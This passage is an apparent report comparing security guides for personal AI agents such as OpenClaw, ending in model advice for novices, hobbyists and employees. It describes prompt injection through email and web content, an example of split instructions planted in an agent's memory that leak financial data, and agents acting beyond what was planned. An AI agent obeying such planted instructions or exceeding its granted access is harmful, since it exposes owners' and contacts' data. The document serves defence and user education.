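| Sensitive data | None | None | None | Limit it | No bank, government or health accounts |
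| Human approval | Not among the five steps | For deleting files, sending data and changing settings | For high-stakes or irreversible actions | For the same, with doubts about whether people read the requests | For sending, deleting, sharing and posting |
| Add-ons | Restrict sources | Review the code first | Trusted publishers only | Vetted directories | Trusted sources only |
| After an incident | Rebuild | Disconnect and reset passwords | Rebuild | Nothing for users | Stop, disconnect, save records, check for changes, tell others |
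| Effects on other people | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Barely covered | A separate step |

All of them advise owners to limit what an agent can reach. Microsoft's reason is that an agent that browses the web and installs add-ons will eventually process something malicious, so owners should plan to contain the damage and recover from it instead of counting on prevention.

### Where they conflict

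The guides disagree about how much isolation is enough. The Chinese guidelines and Microsoft accept a virtual machine, but IMDA warns that a container or virtual machine may need further measures, such as limits on outgoing connections, because containers share the core of the host computer's operating system and an attacker may be able to break out. This risk is lower for virtual machines, which run their own operating system. For most hobbyists, the type of isolation matters less than whether they have signed the agent in to their main email account.

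Singapore's November advisory and the Frontier Model Forum also differ on approval. The advisory tells users to choose one-time approval over "always allow". Users who did this for every action would face the stream of prompts that most of Anthropic's testers approved even when the command was dangerous. The Forum worries that such prompts create an "illusion of oversight". The two positions are compatible if only a few important actions need approval, and the advisory lists some of these, such as sending messages and deleting files.

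The Chinese dos and don'ts advise against reading untrusted documents or visiting websites of unknown origin. An agent that answers email can hardly follow this advice, since strangers write much of what it reads. The Frontier Model Forum describes a more practical rule, which Meta proposed. It allows an agent at most two of the three conditions in Willison's "lethal trifecta" (private data, content from strangers and contact with the outside). Owners can then decide which ability they need least. For example, an agent might read a whole mailbox but send email only to approved addresses.

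The strictest guides advise keeping all sensitive data away from OpenClaw, which rules out most people's mailboxes. The November advisory lets users connect email, but suggests starting with a secondary account and keeping login codes elsewhere. Better isolation in consumer products may justify some of this difference. The milder advice also seems more likely to influence people who have already decided they want help with email.

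### What they leave out

CSA told organizations in May to rebuild a compromised agent, but its list for individuals had no recovery steps. The November advisory largely fixed this. It tells users to look for payments, settings and email forwarding rules that they didn't create, and to save the agent's activity records before deleting anything suspicious.

Changing a password may not be enough because an attacker can plant instructions in an agent's memory. In IMDA's example, one instruction tells the agent to gather all relevant data in one place when it prepares financial reports, and another tells it to copy any such collection to an outside backup. Each looks harmless, but together they send the owner's financial data to the attacker the next time the agent writes a report, even if it has been restarted.

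Only the November advisory has much advice about other people. It advises users to consider whether friends and colleagues would be comfortable with an agent reading their messages, to say when an agent wrote an email, and not to have agents get around paywalls or login requirements. This might not have helped in Andrew's case, since he hadn't asked the agent to cancel anyone's booking.

None of the guides estimates how long each precaution takes or clearly ranks the precautions by how much they help. A reader with half an hour would have to guess where to start.

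### Four questions to ask first

A long list of precautions also can't cover every agent. Anthropic's security team instead asks four questions about each proposed use, which Clinton sets out:

1. What untrusted content does the agent read? This means anything an attacker could plausibly write or change, including outside email, web pages and public code.
2. What can it do, and on whose behalf? Reading is less dangerous than changing things, and running commands or contacting the internet adds further risk.
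3. How far could the damage spread? An agent might affect one file or a whole organization, and the result might be an annoyance or a serious incident.
4. What can its owner see? Ideally, the records show which actions were the agent's and which were the user's.

Suppose someone wants an agent to answer their email. If it has full access to their main account, it reads messages from strangers and can send replies in the owner's name. An attacker could use it to forward years of private correspondence, and the owner might find out only when a friend complained. If the owner instead gives the agent a separate mailbox and lets it only write drafts, it still reads messages from strangers, but an attacker can reach far fewer messages and the owner sees every reply before it goes out.

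An agent that reads no untrusted content is much safer from prompt injection, but it can still delete the wrong folder or, like Anthropic's incident-response agent, do something nobody planned for. Clinton goes too far in arguing that the risk specific to agents is "near zero" in this case.

The fourth question also needs a follow-up about how quickly the owner can stop the agent. Clinton cites a survey in which organizations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. An agent can empty a mailbox in minutes, so noticing the problem helps little if the owner doesn't know how to disconnect the agent.

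### "Don't" and "if you do" in the same message

Guides that discourage something and then explain how to do it may seem to contradict themselves. The best evidence on whether this confuses people comes from sex education courses that recommend both abstinence and condoms.

In 2008, Kristen Underhill and colleagues published a review of 39 trials of these courses. In 23 of the trials, the courses improved at least one type of sexual behavior, such as condom use. The reviewers found no sign that the courses led to more sex or less condom use. The evidence is limited because teenagers reported their own behavior and the courses had no clear effect on sexually transmitted infections. Trials that measure several behaviors will also find some improvements by chance.

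Even so, the review supports starting a guide to agents with the safest option and then giving instructions to people who decline it. It doesn't show which wording works best, or that adults will respond to advice about software the way teenagers respond to advice about sex.

A guide should also give a reason for each instruction. *The Security & Privacy Acceptance Framework (SPAF)* (Das, Faklaris and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on why people don't follow security advice. It finds three barriers: people don't know about the danger, don't think the precaution is worth the trouble, or don't know how to take it. It argues that efforts to change behavior rarely address all three at once.

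"In your email settings, turn off the agent's permission to delete, because it can misread an instruction and empty your mailbox" addresses all three of these barriers, whereas "Use least privilege" addresses none of them for someone who doesn't know the term.

### Too much good advice

The number of instructions matters as much as their wording. In *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020) identified 374 pieces of security advice for ordinary users. The 41 security professionals they asked to rate the advice judged 89 percent of it effective, but also placed 118 pieces among the top five things they would recommend.

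Ordinary users did no better, together putting 146 pieces of advice in their top three. Their priorities had little or no correlation with the professionals'.

The study's method may exaggerate the disagreement. Each professional rated about 38 pieces of advice on average, so they chose priorities without comparing the whole list. Even so, 118 is a lot of top priorities, and some of the professionals' views were out of date. For example, they rated keeping a password until someone compromises it as harmful, although NIST had already stopped supporting routine password changes.

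Shorter guides alone won't solve this, because people read many documents, each with a different list. The average document in the study contained fewer than five pieces of advice, but the US government alone offered 205. Redmiles and colleagues want experts to measure which precautions prevent the most harm and recommend only a minimal set. They also suggest that a single government authority publish the advice. Three Singaporean agencies moved towards this in November by issuing one advisory together.

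The study also suggests that it will be hard to persuade people to isolate their agents. Users typically rated the advice to put internet-connected household devices on a separate network as very time-consuming, disruptive and difficult, and they weren't at all confident that they could follow it. Many would probably feel the same about building a sandbox, so a guide for beginners should recommend a product that already has one.

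### How much effort is a precaution worth?

In 2009, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued that people are often right to ignore security advice because it costs them more than it saves. CACM, a computing magazine, explains one of his examples. Suppose an attack hits 1 percent of people each year and takes 10 hours to clean up. The average loss is:

0.01 × 10 hours = 6 minutes a year

Even advice that prevented every one of these attacks would be worth only about one second of effort a day.

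Requiring people to approve every action an agent takes fails this test badly. Answering fifty prompts a day at five seconds each takes about 25 hours a year. If people stopped 13.6 percent of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, and avoided the same share of losses, the effort would be worthwhile only if they would otherwise lose more than about 186 hours a year to such actions.

One-time precautions do much better. Turning off an agent's permission to delete might take five minutes. If it prevented the whole average loss of six minutes a year, it would save that much time in 10 months. A sandbox that took four hours to build would need 40 years to make up for the time by preventing the same loss. But if the chance of an attack were 10 percent a year and the cleanup took 100 hours, the sandbox would save four hours, on average, in about five months. Isolation is therefore worth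 recommending to people with a lot to lose, but it may not be worth four hours of work for someone whose agent has access to very little.

Herley's calculation leaves out some important losses, such as irreplaceable photos. Many people would spend hours to avoid a small chance of losing them. It also leaves out harm to others, so a precaution may be worthwhile even if it mostly benefits the owner's contacts. In that case, a guide should say that the step protects other people.

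The three model guides below are for a novice, a hobbyist and an employee. They put quick, one-time steps near the top and give a reason for each. Nobody has tested the guides, and the order of the steps is a matter of judgment. They suit the products of December 2026 and would need regular updates.

### For a novice with a consumer agent

The safest option is to paste an email into a chatbot and send the reply yourself. A chatbot with no access to your account can't delete your messages or read any you haven't pasted.

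If you want to use an agent anyway, take these steps, starting with the most important:

1. Connect a secondary email account, and let the agent read and write drafts but not send or delete. This limits the damage from both mistakes and attacks. Use the settings in the app or email service, because an agent may not follow instructions you type in the chat.
2. Keep login codes out of any mailbox the agent can read. Anyone who hijacks the agent could use them to get into your other accounts.
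3. Leave the product's automatic checks on, and require your approval only for important actions such as payments and public posts. Automatic checks can catch dangers you miss, and you are more likely to read requests if they are rare.
4. Save the page for disconnecting the agent on your phone. You may be away from your computer when something goes wrong.

Refuse to give the agent:

- Passwords, login codes or card details, because they let it go beyond the accounts you meant to connect.
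- Access to bank, government or health accounts, because mistakes there can be serious and hard to undo.
- Other people's confidential documents, because those people haven't agreed to the risk.

If the agent does something you didn't expect:

1. Stop it, then disconnect it in the settings of each account. Closing the chat may not stop a task that is already running.
2. Save its activity record before deleting anything. You will need it to find out what the agent read and changed.
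3. Look for messages, payments and forwarding rules you don't recognize. A forwarding rule can keep sending your email to an attacker after the agent is gone. Check the trash folder too, since many email services keep deleted messages for a few weeks.
4. Change the passwords of the accounts it could reach, starting with email, because someone who controls your email can reset your other passwords. If money is missing, call your bank, which may be able to stop the payment.
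5. Tell anyone whose messages may have leaked, so they can watch for scams.
6. Before you reconnect the agent, delete anything in its memory that you don't recognize, because it could contain an attacker's instructions.

### For a hobbyist installing an agent

The safest way to run a program such as OpenClaw is on a separate machine that contains nothing you would mind losing or seeing published, so that even a successful attack would do you little harm.

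Most people will want to connect something useful to it. Before you do, in order of importance:

1. Give the agent its own email address and keys, and run it on a spare computer, a rented server or a virtual machine. You can then cancel the accounts and wipe the machine without losing your own. Ask the agent to open a harmless file on your main computer. If it succeeds, the isolation has a gap.
2. Keep the control page off the internet, set a strong password and install updates promptly. Attackers look for exposed pages, and IMDA reports that OpenClaw had more than 400 known vulnerabilities by late April 2026.
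3. Don't let one agent read private data, read content from strangers and contact the outside world. An attacker needs all three to steal your data, so removing any one of them helps.
4. Choose a model that resists prompt injection. This takes only a few minutes, and some models resist attacks far better than others.
5. Back up the agent's workspace folder to a place it can't reach. An agent that can delete its files could otherwise delete the backup too. According to Microsoft, the workspace folder doesn't include OpenClaw's passwords and keys, so this backup is also less dangerous if someone steals it.

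Some things aren't worth the risk:

- Don't install the agent on your everyday computer or run it from an administrator account. Unless you turn on the sandbox, OpenClaw can open any file that the account can.
- Don't install skills that ask you to download a ZIP file, run a script or enter a password. The Chinese dos and don'ts rule these out, and each request could give a stranger's code a way into your machine.
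- Don't add the agent to a group chat. IMDA warns that OpenClaw may accept instructions from anyone in a shared channel.
- Don't let it publish anything or message strangers without your approval. Your sandbox doesn't protect them.

If you suspect an attack:

1. Cut the machine's internet connection, but don't restart it. This stops data from leaving. By default, OpenClaw keeps its logs in a temporary folder that the computer clears at each restart.
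2. Copy the logs to a USB stick or another safe place. They may show what the attacker took.
3. From another device, cancel every password and key the agent had. A thief can use a stolen key even when your machine is off.
4. Wipe the machine and reinstall everything. Removing one suspicious skill may not be enough, because the attacker could also have changed a setting or scheduled a task.
5. Restore a backup from before the trouble started, and read the memory files before you start the agent. Otherwise you might restore the attacker's instructions as well.
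6. Warn anyone the agent contacted or whose data it held, because they may need to protect their own accounts.

### For an employee

The safest option is an agent that your employer has approved, because the security team can limit its access, see what it does and switch it off. The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026) describes the government's plan for a registry that will track who owns each agent and what it does, and for a set of tools meant to give every government employee a secure assistant.

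If your employer hasn't approved an agent that does what you need:

1. Ask before you connect anything, and answer the four questions in your request. The security team may be able to approve a narrower version, such as read-only access, even if it can't approve the original.
2. Test the idea with made-up data while you wait. You can find out whether the agent is useful without exposing a customer's records.
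3. Ask for a separate account for the agent instead of lending it your login. If something goes wrong, the records will show whether you or the agent did it.
4. Have a person approve anything the agent sends outside the company or changes in a live system. Customers and colleagues will bear the cost of a mistake, and some mistakes are impossible to reverse.

Even if the deadline is tight:

- Don't connect a personal agent to work accounts without permission. Your employer can't easily see what it copied or make its provider delete it.
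- Don't give an agent confidential client or patient records unless the organization has approved and secured it for that purpose. The risk isn't yours to accept.
- Don't let an agent approve its own work. A mistake in the work could go straight through the check that was supposed to catch it.

If something goes wrong:

1. Stop the agent and tell the security team immediately, even if you broke a rule. They can cancel access in systems you can't reach, and every minute may matter.
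2. Leave the logs and the machine as they are. The team needs them to work out what happened.
3. Write down every account, folder and service the agent could reach. An attacker may have moved beyond the place where you noticed the problem.
4. Wait for the team to rebuild the agent before using it again. CSA advises organizations to check its memory and connected services as well, since restarting the agent leaves them unchanged.

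Employers can make this advice easier to follow by answering requests quickly and being lenient with people who promptly report mistakes. They also need a tested off switch. Clinton recommends preparing several levels of shutdown, so that a company can block one risky action, remove one group's access or disconnect every agent. A security team that can only shut down everything may hesitate when a single agent misbehaves.
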